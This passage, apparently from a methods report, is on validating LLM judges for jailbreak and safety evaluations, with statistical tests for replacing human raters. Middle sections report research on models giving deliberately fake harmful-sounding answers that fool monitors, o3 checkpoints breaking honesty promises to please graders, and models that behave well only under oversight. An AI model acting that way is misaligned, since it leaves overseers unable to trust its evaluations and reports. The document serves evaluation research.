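Despite these limits, the published attack success rates remain in doubt, because they count exactly the responses that a judge flags. In this audit, 78% of the responses that StrongREJECT flagged were harmless according to the human labels. Even a fairly accurate judge can have precision this low when an attack makes thousands of mostly unsuccessful attempts. The judge in the running example would also have a precision of 22% if 1.5% of the responses were harmful.

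### A judge that works on one model and fails on another

*MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, May 2026) provides evidence on responses that nobody appears to have filtered in the same way. The benchmark contains 10,389 attacks, each a conversation of two to six turns. The researchers tested five models with two judges, Llama Guard (a Meta model trained to classify harmful text) and a general-purpose GPT model, and had people label a sample of the responses.

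The paper gives agreement, kappa and the false-flag rate for each model. The counts below are calculated from those figures, which are consistent with a sample of 149 responses per model.

| Model attacked | Harmful, by human label | Llama Guard catches | GPT judge catches | Llama Guard's false flags | GPT judge's false flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 134 | 109 (81%) | 5 (4%) | 9 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
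| Qwen3 8B | 140 | 114 (81%) | 13 (9%) | 5 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 108 | 98 (91%) | 28 (26%) | 1 of 41 | 1 of 41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 104 | 79 (76%) | 93 (89%) | 8 of 45 | 6 of 45 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 138 | 107 (78%) | 127 (92%) | 0 of 11 | 2 of 11 |

The GPT judge caught about nine in ten harmful responses from Gemini and GPT-4.1-mini, but almost none from DeepSeek. An evaluator who had validated it on Gemini alone would have had no warning of the DeepSeek failures. The judge was strictest with a model from its own developer, so bias toward its own model family does not explain the pattern.

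The exact figures may be unreliable. The GPT judge flagged only 3% of DeepSeek's responses in the labelled sample, but 27% across the full benchmark. Chance cannot plausibly explain a gap that large in a random sample of 149. The sample may not have been random, or the judge may have changed between the two experiments. The paper's main text names GPT-4o-mini as the judge, while the caption for the human evaluation names GPT-4.1-mini. The false-flag rates are also uncertain because some models have very few harmless responses.

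The full benchmark supports the same conclusion without using the human sample. Llama Guard ranked DeepSeek the most vulnerable of the five models, with an attack success rate of 83% on the first attempt, and Gemini the least vulnerable, with 68%. The GPT judge ranked DeepSeek the least vulnerable, with 27%, and GPT-4.1-mini the most vulnerable, with 80%, so at least one of the rankings must be wrong. Newer judges did not resolve the disagreement, since Qwen3Guard put DeepSeek's rate at 74% and gpt-oss-safeguard put it at 44%.

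### New harm types, criteria and languages

Disagreement also depends on the kind of harm. Song and colleagues measured how often two judges' flags overlapped on DeepSeek's responses. Qwen3Guard agreed with the GPT judge 91% of the time on financial theft and economic crimes, but only 22% of the time on unlicensed legal or governance advice.

In May 2026, Vishnubhotla and colleagues found a similar contrast with six general-purpose judges. One group of requests was for advice in regulated fields such as finance, or for automated decisions about people. The other covered violence, self-harm, criminal activity and similar subjects. Each judge answered six yes-or-no questions about a response, including whether it was safe and whether it refused the request. The table shows how well the judges agreed with each other on the English responses.

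| | Krippendorff's alpha | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Regulated advice: is the response safe? | −0.04 | 74% |
| Violence and similar: is the response safe? | 0.60 | 92% |
| Violence and similar: did the model refuse? | 0.90 | 95% |
| Violence and similar: is it culturally sensitive? | 0.03 | 54% |

On regulated advice, the judges agreed about safety no more than chance would predict, partly because they applied different policies. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of these responses unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice, while other judges called nearly all of them safe. A judge validated on violent content may therefore be applying an untested policy when it grades financial advice.

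Writing down the policy may not fix this. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges with new information and different definitions of safety. The judges could learn from new information, but seldom changed a verdict when the context or definition differed from their existing notion of safety. An evaluator who adds a harm type to the rubric therefore needs to test whether the addition changes the judge's verdicts.

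A judge's verdict can also change with the language of the response. In one case that Vishnubhotla and colleagues examined, Gemini 2.5 Flash called a response safe in English but called its Hindi translation unsafe because it had no warnings, although the English version had none either. Judges were also inconsistent within English. When the researchers changed only a response's tone, structure or length, the alpha for each judge's agreement with itself about safety ranged from 0.08 to 0.65.

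Checks of judges in other languages can rely on very few responses per language. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to grade three models in ten languages and compared its grades with human grades on 300 responses. The grades differed by 4.6%, which is reassuring as an average, but the sample contained only ten responses per language per model. Even if a judge grades all ten correctly, its true error rate could be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. For the less common languages, the human raters read machine translations, which can lose the nuance that makes a response harmful or harmless.

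### Repeated attempts collect false flags

So far the responses have differed from the test set by accident. Attacks that make many attempts add pressure on the measurement itself, because they need only one flag to count as successful. If a judge wrongly flags a share f of harmless responses, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in n harmless attempts is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

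The judge in the running example has a false-flag rate of 5%, so 20 harmless attempts give a 64% chance of a "successful" attack.

| False-flag rate | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 20 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 64% | 99% |
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 10% |

Even a false-flag rate of 0.1% would produce about ten false flags in the 10,000 attempts that Best-of-N allows. An attack that samples more gives the judge more chances to be wrong, so it will look stronger than an equally ineffective attack that samples less, even if nobody designed it to exploit the judge's errors.

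Real errors are not fully independent, because attempts at the same request have a lot in common. At the other extreme, a judge might wrongly flag every response to 5% of requests and no response to the rest. The false success rate after 20 attempts would then still be 5%. The true rate lies between 5% and the 64% expected if errors were independent, and an evaluator can find it only by having people label complete sets of attempts.

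Success rates over multiple attempts are common. With the GPT judge, Song and colleagues' success rate against DeepSeek rose from 27% on one attempt to 67% within five and 78% within ten. Some of that rise is probably real, since a model that usually refuses may comply occasionally, but the judge's verdicts alone cannot show how much.

Selecting prompts can have the same effect as repeating them. To build MultiBreak, Song and colleagues kept attacks that their judges flagged on most test models, trained attack generators on them and repeated the process. This favours attacks that work, but also attacks that draw false flags. For Llama 3.1 8B, Gemini and GPT-4.1-mini, success rates were lower under both judges not used for this selection than under the two used in the main experiments. For GPT-4.1-mini, the rates were 68% and 59%, compared with 75% and 80%. The difference could also arise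 because the judges not used for selection apply stricter standards, so only human labels would show how many of the extra flags are false.

An attack can also use a judge's scores directly, as GCG-REINFORCE does. In the coin-flip audit, human ratings showed no clear tendency for responses to become more harmful as the attacks progressed. This may be partly because people rated only flagged responses, most of which were not outright refusals even at the start of the attacks.

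### Style can change a verdict

A judge may learn to recognise the usual style of safe responses instead of their content. Suppose 80% of the safe responses in a test set contain an apology and none of the harmful ones do. A program that labelled responses safe if they contained an apology, and harmful otherwise, would have a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 80% without any ability to recognise harm. It would label any harmful response that contained an apology as safe.

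*Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested for this with 11 judges and 4,606 responses. Each judge compared a response with a copy that differed only in a feature irrelevant to safety, such as apologetic wording or extra length, so the right answer was always a tie. GPT-4 Turbo almost always rated the apologetic copy safer. Command R tended to choose the version without the apology, and Command R Plus was hardly affected.

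The effect was much smaller in a more realistic test, where the judges compared responses from two different models. Adding apologetic wording to one model's responses changed its win rate by about 15 percentage points with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, and by less with the other judges. That is still enough to reverse a close comparison. The experiment used 2024 models and pairs of responses, so the figures do not directly give error rates for a current judge that grades one response at a time.

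Judges that agreed more with people were not necessarily less affected by style, so an evaluator has to measure robustness separately from agreement. Larger models were not always more robust than smaller ones. Carefully chosen panels did better on both agreement and robustness but remained sensitive to style.

In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) ran a test closer to ordinary safety grading. They took 100 responses, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite each as a bulleted list, a news report and a story. A person who had not seen the judges' verdicts then labelled the rewrites. These labels matched the original ones on 99% to 100% of items, so the rewriting had left the harm almost unchanged. The table shows the share of harmful responses each judge missed.

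| Judge | Original wording | News style | Story style |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% | 24% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 52% | 70% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 4% | 2% |

Rewriting the 50 harmful responses as stories raised the number that the HarmBench classifier missed from 6 to 18. Llama Guard 3 missed no more than before, but it wrongly flagged more harmless stories. Reformatting responses as bulleted lists made little difference to any judge. With only 50 harmful responses, the smaller changes could be due to chance, but the HarmBench result would matter to anyone comparing a model that often writes fiction with one that does not.

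People can also write text to sway a judge's verdict, so testing the judge only on ordinary changes of style does not show how badly it can fail.

### Answers that sound harmful but are useless

Some models give answers that lead judges to overstate harm. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* describes models that respond to harmful requests with answers that sound dangerous but are subtly wrong, making them harmless in practice. These answers fooled every tested monitor that examined only the model's output. More capable models were better at producing such answers, and the tendency to produce them varied unpredictably even within a model family.

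Flagging a fake answer as harmful is correct under HarmBench's criteria but a false positive under a rubric based on usable harm. An evaluator who relies on such flags to report usable harm could therefore rank a model that gives many fake answers as less safe than one that gives fewer but real harmful answers.

The human labels may also be wrong, because crowdworkers may miss the same subtle errors as the judge. Experts can check some of these answers, and for tasks such as code an evaluator can test whether the output works. The researchers could reliably detect the dishonest answers with simple classifiers applied to the model's internal activations, but outside evaluators often lack access to the activations of the model they are testing.

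### Training that teaches models to please graders

Training can apply the same pressure as repeated attacks, but on a much larger scale. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader is a judge that makes mistakes, the model may learn to produce outputs the judge overrates. It may also learn a more general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing that.

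Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether a model does what its developers want or what the grader rewards. Because the model behaves the same either way when the two coincide, the researchers trained two copies of it on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, the preferences were reversed. Any difference in the copies' later behaviour shows whose preferences the model follows.

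They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model could finish a coding task only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
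| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader. Across 14 coding evaluations, versions from later in the run also tended to side more with the grader against users or developers, although the strength of the trend varied. In a separate experiment, training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points.

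Theoretical work suggests a possible reason, which is that trying to satisfy the grader works in many training environments, while a habit suited to one environment does not. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, even when it is rare at the start. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, proposes a formal way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. Such measurements could eventually show which training runs are likely to produce grader-pleasing behaviour.

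In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the o3 experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The o3 versions also lacked the safety training that released models normally receive. The evidence justifies testing for the effect, but not assuming that a given model shows it.

A model that tries to please its grader can cause two problems for safety evaluation. It may produce outputs that exploit the judge's mistakes, which human labels on those outputs will reveal. Or it may behave well during the evaluation because it expects a grader, and differently elsewhere. Better validation of the judge cannot solve this second problem, because the judge and the human raters will correctly agree that the responses are harmless, and the harm rate will still be misleading. Højmark and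 colleagues point out that a high score on an alignment evaluation could then no longer distinguish a reliably well-behaved model from one that behaves well only under oversight.

### Why training and evaluation need different judges

If developers use the same judge for training and evaluation, the evaluation will count responses that exploit the judge's mistakes as improvements. For example, suppose a judge's safety score is the response's true safety plus an error, and the two are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. If choosing responses by that score raises the average score by 10 points, average true safety rises by only 5, and the other 5 points come from the judge's errors.

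A separate judge whose errors were unrelated would measure the true gain of 5 points, but real judges share some errors. With a correlation of 0.39, the average Kohli found among nine judges on a language task, a second judge would measure a gain of about 7 points. Using the second judge would remove about three-fifths of the illusory gain.

Training a model against one judge may teach it to exploit weaknesses that many judges share. The AI Accelerator Institute describes an experiment in which models trained against one judge learned deceptive responses that also scored highly on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark that uses a model judge. Developers should therefore not use the evaluation judge to train the model, select training data, or choose between model versions. Picking the highest-scoring of many versions also favors responses that exploit the judge, though more weakly than training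 does. Developers also need human labels on the trained model's responses, because labels on the earlier model's responses cannot reveal judging mistakes that only the trained model exploits.

### Building a stress set

Evaluators can check for all these failures before the handoff with a stress set, a collection of difficult responses that they keep separate from the main test set. The stress set needs three main parts, each with its own human labels.

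The first test set consists of rewrites meant to preserve meaning. The evaluator takes responses with reliable labels and has a model change their style, length or language. People then label the rewrites without seeing the original labels or the judge's verdicts, because the rewriting model may soften dangerous details. If it made one in ten harmful responses harmless and the evaluator kept the original labels, a perfect judge would appear to miss 10% of the harmful responses.

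Rewriting harmful responses is an efficient way to test the judge because each rewrite can be compared with its original. Suppose the judge catches 90 of 100 harmful responses in their original wording and 75 after rewriting. It misses 17 that it had caught and catches 2 that it had missed. If style had no effect, changes in the two directions would be equally likely, and a split at least as uneven as 17 to 2 would occur in fewer than one in a thousand tests. The same catch rates from two unrelated samples of 100 would be weaker evidence (p ≈ 0.005).

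Another part consists of responses from held-out models, which the evaluator did not use to write or adjust the judge's prompt. These models should come from several developers and include the newest one available, since it probably resembles future models most closely. If the metric covers attacks, the set also needs responses to attacks that the evaluator did not use for tuning. As in the main test set, people should label some cleared responses as well as flagged ones.

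The remaining part covers held-out harm types. An evaluator might adjust the judge's prompt using violence and cybercrime, then test it on financial advice and self-harm. It also helps to have both people and the judge grade some responses under two versions of the policy that should lead to different verdicts. If people change their labels and the judge does not, the judge is applying a built-in standard of safety instead of the written policy.

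If a metric counts an attack as successful when the judge flags any response, the stress set should include complete runs of attempts. The evaluator can then take the requests for which people found every response harmless and find the share for which the judge flagged at least one response. This share is the false success rate, and measuring it directly avoids assuming that the judge's errors are independent.

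Public collections such as JudgeStressTest can supplement the set. But JudgeStressTest was built from items chosen because older judges failed on them, so results on it are a poor guide to a judge's usual accuracy, and developers may since have trained on it.

The evaluator should report the results for each part separately, because the overall average depends on an arbitrary mix of difficult items. The worst result deserves the most attention, but it also calls for the most caution because chance alone can produce it. If a judge has a true sensitivity of 90% on each of ten groups, and each group contains 20 harmful responses, the lowest measured sensitivity will be 80% or less about three times in four. The evaluator should label a fresh sample from the group where the judge did worst before rejecting the judge or rewriting its prompt.

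## Deciding whether the judge may replace the raters

The tests so far produce many figures, but someone still has to decide how good the judge must be before it replaces the human raters, and how much evidence is enough.

### The informal rule and its small samples

Researchers commonly accept a judge if it agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other. *Chain of Risk* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) applied this rule to two judges that scored the reasoning and final answers of 15 models on 20 safety principles. Three people scored 80 samples with the same rubric. Judges and people agreed on whether a score was high enough to count as unsafe with a Cohen's kappa of 0.71 for reasoning and 0.74 for final answers, compared with 0.62 and 0.68 between people.

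Each of the 80 samples was scored on every principle, giving 1,600 scores, but the scores are not independent because a judge that misreads a sample can get several of that sample's scores wrong. The samples also include few examples of each harm. If each principle were the main problem in four of the 80 samples, a judge that caught all four could still, at 95% confidence, miss about half of such violations in general.

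*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used the same rule for a benchmark of chatbot behaviour, such as flattery or pretending to be human, that encourages unhealthy attachment. Two people labelled each of 90 responses. The judge, Claude Opus 4.6, agreed with the human labellers 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71), and they agreed with each other 88.9% of the time (kappa 0.76). Huang and colleagues concluded that the judge was about as consistent with people as people were with each other.

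The two people agreed on 80 of the 90 responses. On each of the other ten, the judge matched exactly one person, since there were only two possible labels. The totals imply that the judge contradicted both people on 7 of the 80 responses where they agreed. Its agreement was 2.2 points below the human level, with a 95% confidence interval from about 9 points below to 4.5 points above. This sample is therefore too small to rule out that the judge is clearly worse than people. Even if the judge truly matched the human level, an evaluator would need about 260 such responses for an 80% chance of ruling out a shortfall of 5 points.

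Huang and colleagues later ran a second check on 180 new responses, 20 for each of the benchmark's nine requirements. The table shows the total and four of the requirements.

| Requirement | People with each other | Judge with people |
|---|---|---|
| No fabricated personal information | 95% | 97.5% |
| No emotional expression | 85% | 92.5% |
| No undue deference | 80% | 70% |
| No flattery | 90% | 70% |
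| All nine | 86.7% | 82.2% |

The overall kappas were 0.65 for the judge and 0.73 for people, a wider gap than in the first sample. The first sample averaged only about ten responses per requirement, too few to reveal the problem with flattery. Even the 20-point gap in the second sample could be chance (p ≈ 0.09), although two judges from other companies did slightly worse on the same responses.

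### The alternative annotator test

A formal test starts from a margin, the largest shortfall against human raters that the evaluator will accept. In a non-inferiority test, the evaluator assumes that the judge falls short by at least the margin and keeps that assumption unless the data contradict it. Having too little data therefore makes the judge less likely to pass.

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned this idea into a procedure that needs at least three raters and, in most cases, 50 to 100 items:

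1. Set one rater aside. For each item, find the share of the remaining raters who gave the same label as the judge, and the share who gave the same label as the rater set aside.
2. Calculate the judge's advantage probability, ρᶠ, which is the share of items on which the judge matches the remaining raters at least as well as the set-aside rater does. The rater's advantage probability, ρʰ, is the share on which the rater does at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both.
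3. Subtract an allowance, ε, from the rater's figure, because the judge is cheaper. Use a t-test to check whether ρᶠ is greater than ρʰ − ε.
4. Repeat for every rater and correct the results for multiple testing.
5. Calculate the winning rate, the share of raters against whom the judge passes the t-test. The judge may replace the raters if this is at least one half.

The test statistic for each rater is

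t = (d̄ − ε) / (s / √n)

where d̄ = ρʰ − ρᶠ, n is the number of items and s is the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences. A large negative value favours the judge.

Suppose a rater and the judge both label 100 items. The judge is strictly closer to the other raters on 16, the rater is closer on 12, and the remaining 72 are ties. The judge's advantage probability is (16 + 72) / 100 = 0.88 and the rater's is (12 + 72) / 100 = 0.84, so d̄ is −0.04. The standard deviation is 0.53. With ε at 0.1,

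t = (−0.04 − 0.1) / (0.53 / 10) = −2.64

and the p-value is about 0.005, so the judge wins against this rater. With ε at 0, t is −0.75 and p is about 0.23, so it does not. The judge did slightly better than the rater in the sample, but 100 items are not enough to show that it is really better.

The Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which corrects for multiple testing, makes winning harder. With three raters, the evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares them with 0.009, 0.018 and 0.027. If the other two raters' p-values were 0.015 and 0.20, the judge would win against two of the three raters and pass. If the 0.015 were 0.02 instead, it would win against only one and fail.

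The choice of ε strongly affects whether a judge passes. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the raters are experts, 0.15 for skilled workers and 0.1 for crowdworkers, mainly because expert labels cost more. In their experiments, nearly every model passed when ε was above 0.3 and nearly every model failed when it was below 0.05. An evaluator who picks ε after seeing the data can therefore often get the result they want. The suggested values also suit safety grading poorly, because the high price of experts is no reason to tolerate more missed harms. Calderon and colleagues accept other values if the researcher can justify them, including by how serious mistakes would be.

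They tried the test on six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and ten datasets, with tasks ranging from labelling restaurant reviews to describing skin lesions. With plain prompts, at least one model passed on eight of the datasets, and 25 of the 56 pairings of model and dataset passed. With four worked examples added to the prompt, two models passed on a ninth dataset, where the task is rating news summaries.

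No model passed on MT-Bench, the source of the well-known finding that GPT-4 agreed with experts more often than the experts agreed with each other. A lack of data may partly explain this, since each expert labelled only about 80 of the items and most items had just two raters.

A dataset's overall result could also hide differences between tasks. On skin lesions, every model passed on colour but struggled with shape. On emotional support for queer teenagers, every model passed on sensitivity, but none passed on four of the other nine qualities.

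The test works badly when many raters each label only a few items. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) had 288 raters make ten comparisons each, so the individual t-tests had too little power for the winning rate to be informative. Calderon and colleagues recommend at least 30 items per rater.

### Equivalence tests

A non-inferiority test has one margin because it only checks whether the judge is worse than the raters. A figure such as a harm rate can be too high or too low, so it needs an equivalence test, which has an upper and a lower limit. The usual method is to run two one-sided tests. The judge passes only if one test shows that its difference from the raters is below the upper limit and the other shows that it is above the lower limit.

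Suppose people and the judge label the same responses, and the evaluator will accept a difference of 1 percentage point in the harm rate.

| | 2,000 responses | 4,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Judge flags, people clear | 30 | 60 |
| Judge clears, people flag | 20 | 40 |
| Judge's harm rate minus the human rate | +0.5 points | +0.5 points |
| Ordinary test for any difference | p = 0.16 | p = 0.046 |
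| Test that the difference is below +1 point | p = 0.08 | p = 0.02 |
| Test that the difference is above −1 point | p < 0.001 | p < 0.001 |

With 2,000 responses, the evaluator finds no significant difference but cannot show equivalence either. With 4,000, the difference is statistically significant but small enough to accept. If finding no significant difference were enough to justify replacing the raters, an evaluator could meet that standard by collecting too little data.

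*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) applied equivalence testing to agreement within a group of raters. The study replaced one person at a time with GPT-4o mini and recalculated Krippendorff's alpha, using the same random resamples of the items for the original and altered groups. The equivalence margin came from the difference in alpha between two separate groups of people.

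On movie ratings, alpha was 0.199 with or without the model, and the model passed (p = 0.004 for the weaker of the two tests). On the truthfulness of political statements, alpha was 0.098 without the model and 0.100 with it. Although these averages were nearly identical, the model failed (p = 0.155) because the results varied too much to establish equivalence within the margin of 0.034.

But passing this test would be weak evidence for a handoff. People barely agreed with each other on either task, and replacing one person among many hardly changes the group's agreement. On the political statements, replacing one of the 43 raters' labels with random ones lowered alpha only from 0.098 to 0.090. That drop is well inside the margin, so with less noisy estimates even random labels would have passed. The p-values for movie ratings also tended to fall as He and colleagues drew more resamples, although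 resampling adds no new human labels.

*AltRA-Test* (November 2026), a variant of the alternative annotator test, addresses some of these problems. It replaces one of the human labels on each item with the judge's and checks whether the panel's reliability falls by more than a margin, which accounts for the number of labels per item. The decision comes directly from the spread of the resampled results. The test suits crowdsourced data because the same people do not have to label every item. But the margin also grows with human disagreement, so evaluators still need to check how reliable the raters were.

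### Fixed pass marks

Other researchers set pass marks on familiar statistics. Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, tested 54 models on 1,994 answers that three experts had also compared with reference answers. First, a judge's scores had to have a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score, and 36 judges passed. Correlation ignores constant leniency or harshness, so the researchers then calculated

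z = (judge's average kappa with the experts − experts' average kappa with each other) / standard deviation of the experts' kappas

Han and colleagues called a judge human-like if z was between −1 and 1, and super-consistent if it was above 1. Of the 36 judges, 23 were human-like and 4 were super-consistent. Super-consistency could mean greater reliability, but they point out that it could also come from oversimplifying difficult cases.

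Three experts form only three pairs, so the standard deviation in this formula is a rough estimate. When some pairs agree much less than others, the standard deviation grows and the test becomes easier to pass. The cutoff also matters, since only 12 judges count as human-like if z must be within 0.5 of zero, but 33 do if it must be within 1.96.

Test publishers faced the same decision with essays long before LLM judges. Williamson, Xi and Breyer, of the Educational Testing Service, set out three main requirements in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (2012):

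- The weighted kappa and the correlation between machine and human scores should each be at least 0.70.
- Neither should be more than 0.10 below the figure for two human scorers.
- The average machine score should be within 0.15 standard deviations of the average human score, and within 0.10 for every subgroup of test-takers.

The last requirement, which catches a machine that ranks essays well but marks them all too high, also works for yes-or-no safety labels. The judge in the running example fails it because the harm rate it reports is 4.25 points, or 0.17 standard deviations, too high. That judge also fails the first requirement, with a kappa of 0.61. The *EUDAIMONIA* judge would have met both kappa requirements on the first sample, with a kappa of 0.71 against 0.76 for people, but its kappa of 0.65 on the second sample is below the minimum. A pass mark applied to a single estimate does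 not account for sampling error, and whether a judge meets a pass mark on kappa also depends on how common harm is in the test set.

### How a judge that finds nothing can pass

An overall comparison with people can hide a failure to detect rare harms, even when the evaluator uses a formal test. Take 100 responses, of which 5 are harmful, and three raters who label all of them correctly. A program that marks every response safe ties with each rater on the 95 harmless responses and loses on the 5 harmful ones. With ε at 0.1, the alternative annotator test gives

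t = (0.05 − 0.1) / 0.0219 = −2.28

and a p-value of about 0.012 for every rater. After the correction for multiple testing, the program wins against all three raters. It gets a perfect winning rate without finding a single harmful response.

Calderon and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, and their dataset of news summaries contains an example. People gave 89% of the summaries the top score for factual consistency. Mistral 7B also gave most of them the top score, and it was the only model to pass the test for that quality.

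They correct for this by weighting each item by the inverse of its label's frequency, where the label is the majority label of the remaining raters. In the example, each harmful response gets a weight of 20 and each harmless one a weight of about 1.05, so the two groups count equally. The program's advantage probability falls from 0.95 to 0.5, while each rater's stays at 1, and the program fails.

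Weighting cannot make up for a shortage of harmful responses. The effective sample size is

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

which here is about 19, although people labelled 100 responses. The weighted test also combines misses and false flags in one figure, so a judge can make up for missing many harmful responses by wrongly flagging very few harmless ones. An evaluator who cares about misses needs a separate requirement for sensitivity.

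### Which people would the judge replace?

The results of all these comparisons depend on the human raters. Calderon and colleagues found in simulations that the same judge passed more easily when the raters were less reliable. They warn that somebody could choose weak raters on purpose. They recommend using experts where possible, publishing the agreement between raters, and keeping ε at 0.1 or below when that agreement is low.

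The standard test also treats the other raters' labels as correct, so a judge that always gives the majority label gets a perfect score. If only a few raters recognise a slur or a threat, the judge scores higher by agreeing with those who missed it. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to such minority labels or to the raters most likely to notice the harm.

In a related version of the test, one expert sets the standard and the judge would replace non-experts. The expert labels the items, and the evaluator checks whether the judge matches those labels as well as the non-experts do. This suits safety teams that have one specialist and a pool of hired labellers. But the labellers may agree poorly with the specialist, which would make the test too easy to pass. In the DICES data, the majority of the crowd often called conversations safe that the expert called unsafe. A judge could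 do as well as that crowd and still miss much of what the expert would flag.

Raters may also skip the items they find hardest. In *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026), three graduate students in an alternative annotator test could discard items they felt unable to evaluate. The test's result does not cover the discarded items, but a judge that replaces the raters will have to grade items like them.

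*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, compared a model judge with non-expert human graders. It measured each grader's average error against expert scores, as a share of the scoring scale. Three administrative assistants graded 47 school essays, and three research assistants with at most introductory college biology graded 48 answers to specialist biology questions. The judge was GPT-4.1, prompted with the experts' rubric.

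On essays, the judge's error was 3 percentage points lower than the non-experts' average of about 16%, a statistically significant difference. On biology, it was 1.5 points lower than their average of about 14%, but the difference was not significant. The biology result depends on the analysis, because the gap was 5.3 points and significant before Dev and colleagues adjusted for differences between individual graders. The judge cost less than a thousandth as much as the non-experts.

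Dev and colleagues recommend using such judges to replace or assist non-expert graders in large evaluations, but they describe their human comparison as small and preliminary. The comparison also leaves out safety grading, because non-experts did not grade the HarmBench responses used to test the judges. GPT-4.1's average error on those responses was about 10% of the scale. The study measured judges against expert scores, so it cannot show that a judge could replace the experts.

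Evaluators should also consider how many people the judge would replace. The judge in the running example is as accurate as any one of the human raters in the earlier comparison, but less accurate than a majority vote of three. If the evaluation has been using three-person panels, the handoff would increase the share of missed harmful responses from 2.8% to 10%. Tests that compare the judge with one rater at a time, or replace one panel member's label with the judge's, do not measure this loss. An evaluator who plans to replace the whole panel has to compare the judge with the panel's verdict.

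Sometimes the judge would not replace anyone, because the developer could never have paid people to label so many responses. The realistic alternative may then be a keyword filter or a much smaller human sample. A judge that performs worse than human raters could still improve on the filter, but the evaluator should then describe it as better than the filter, not as equal to human raters.

### A decision rule written in advance

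Evaluators can avoid many of these problems by writing down the rule before they see the test results. It should name the people who set the standard, the people whom the judge would replace and the margins. Suppose an expert panel supplies the reference labels, and trained raters who have been working alone label the same responses without seeing the panel's verdicts. A rule for this case might be:

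| Measure | Requirement, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity on all responses | Less than 5 points below the raters' |
| Specificity on all responses | Less than 2 points below the raters' |
| Sensitivity for each model family and harm type | Above 80% |
| Specificity for each model family and harm type | Above 90% |

The floors also apply to the groups in the stress set, including held-out models and harm types. All the figures here are illustrative, and an evaluator testing whether a model helps with biological weapons would probably want a higher floor for sensitivity.

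Sensitivity and specificity need separate margins because they affect different numbers of responses. In the running example, losing 5 points of sensitivity adds 25 missed harmful responses, while losing only 2 points of specificity adds 190 false flags and raises the reported harm rate by 1.9 points. The evaluator may still accept false flags more readily, because people can review flagged responses, while a missed response usually stays hidden.

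Testing these requirements takes many labeled responses. Suppose the judge and the raters both have 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and err independently. An 80% chance of passing each of the first two requirements then takes about 445 harmful responses for the sensitivity test and 1,470 harmless responses for the specificity test. Widening the sensitivity margin to 10 points reduces the number of harmful responses to about 110. An evaluator who cannot collect the larger sample should choose the wider margin openly, before the test, and accept that it allows a worse judge to pass.

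The floors are also hard to meet. The judge must catch at least 79 of 90 harmful responses in a group to show that its sensitivity there is above 80%. A judge with a true sensitivity of 90% will do so about 81% of the time, but it will pass in all of ten separate groups only about 12% of the time. A rule that requires the judge to pass in every group would therefore usually reject a good judge unless the samples were much larger.

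A partial handoff avoids this by using the judge only in the groups where it passes. The per-task results in *EUDAIMONIA* and in Calderon and colleagues' experiments suggest that this would often be useful. For example, an evaluator might let the judge grade responses for fabricated personal details and keep human raters for flattery, although 20 responses per requirement are too few to settle either choice.

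Testing many groups also gives a bad judge more chances to pass by luck. If its true sensitivity is exactly 80% in each of ten groups, it has about a 40% chance of passing in at least one. Calderon and colleagues recommend testing each domain separately, correcting for multiple testing across all of them, and reporting how many domains the judge passed.

Even a partial handoff can save most of the money. If human raters keep only the harm types that make up a tenth of the 10,000 responses, human labels at $1.84 each would cost about $1,840 instead of $18,400. The human raters and the model judge would have different error rates, so the evaluator should not compare harm rates between the two sets of harm types without a correction.

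The evaluator can also have people review every response the judge flags and accept the judge's other verdicts. In the running example, people would review 925 responses. They could remove the false flags but would never see the 50 misses, so the judge still has to meet the sensitivity requirement.

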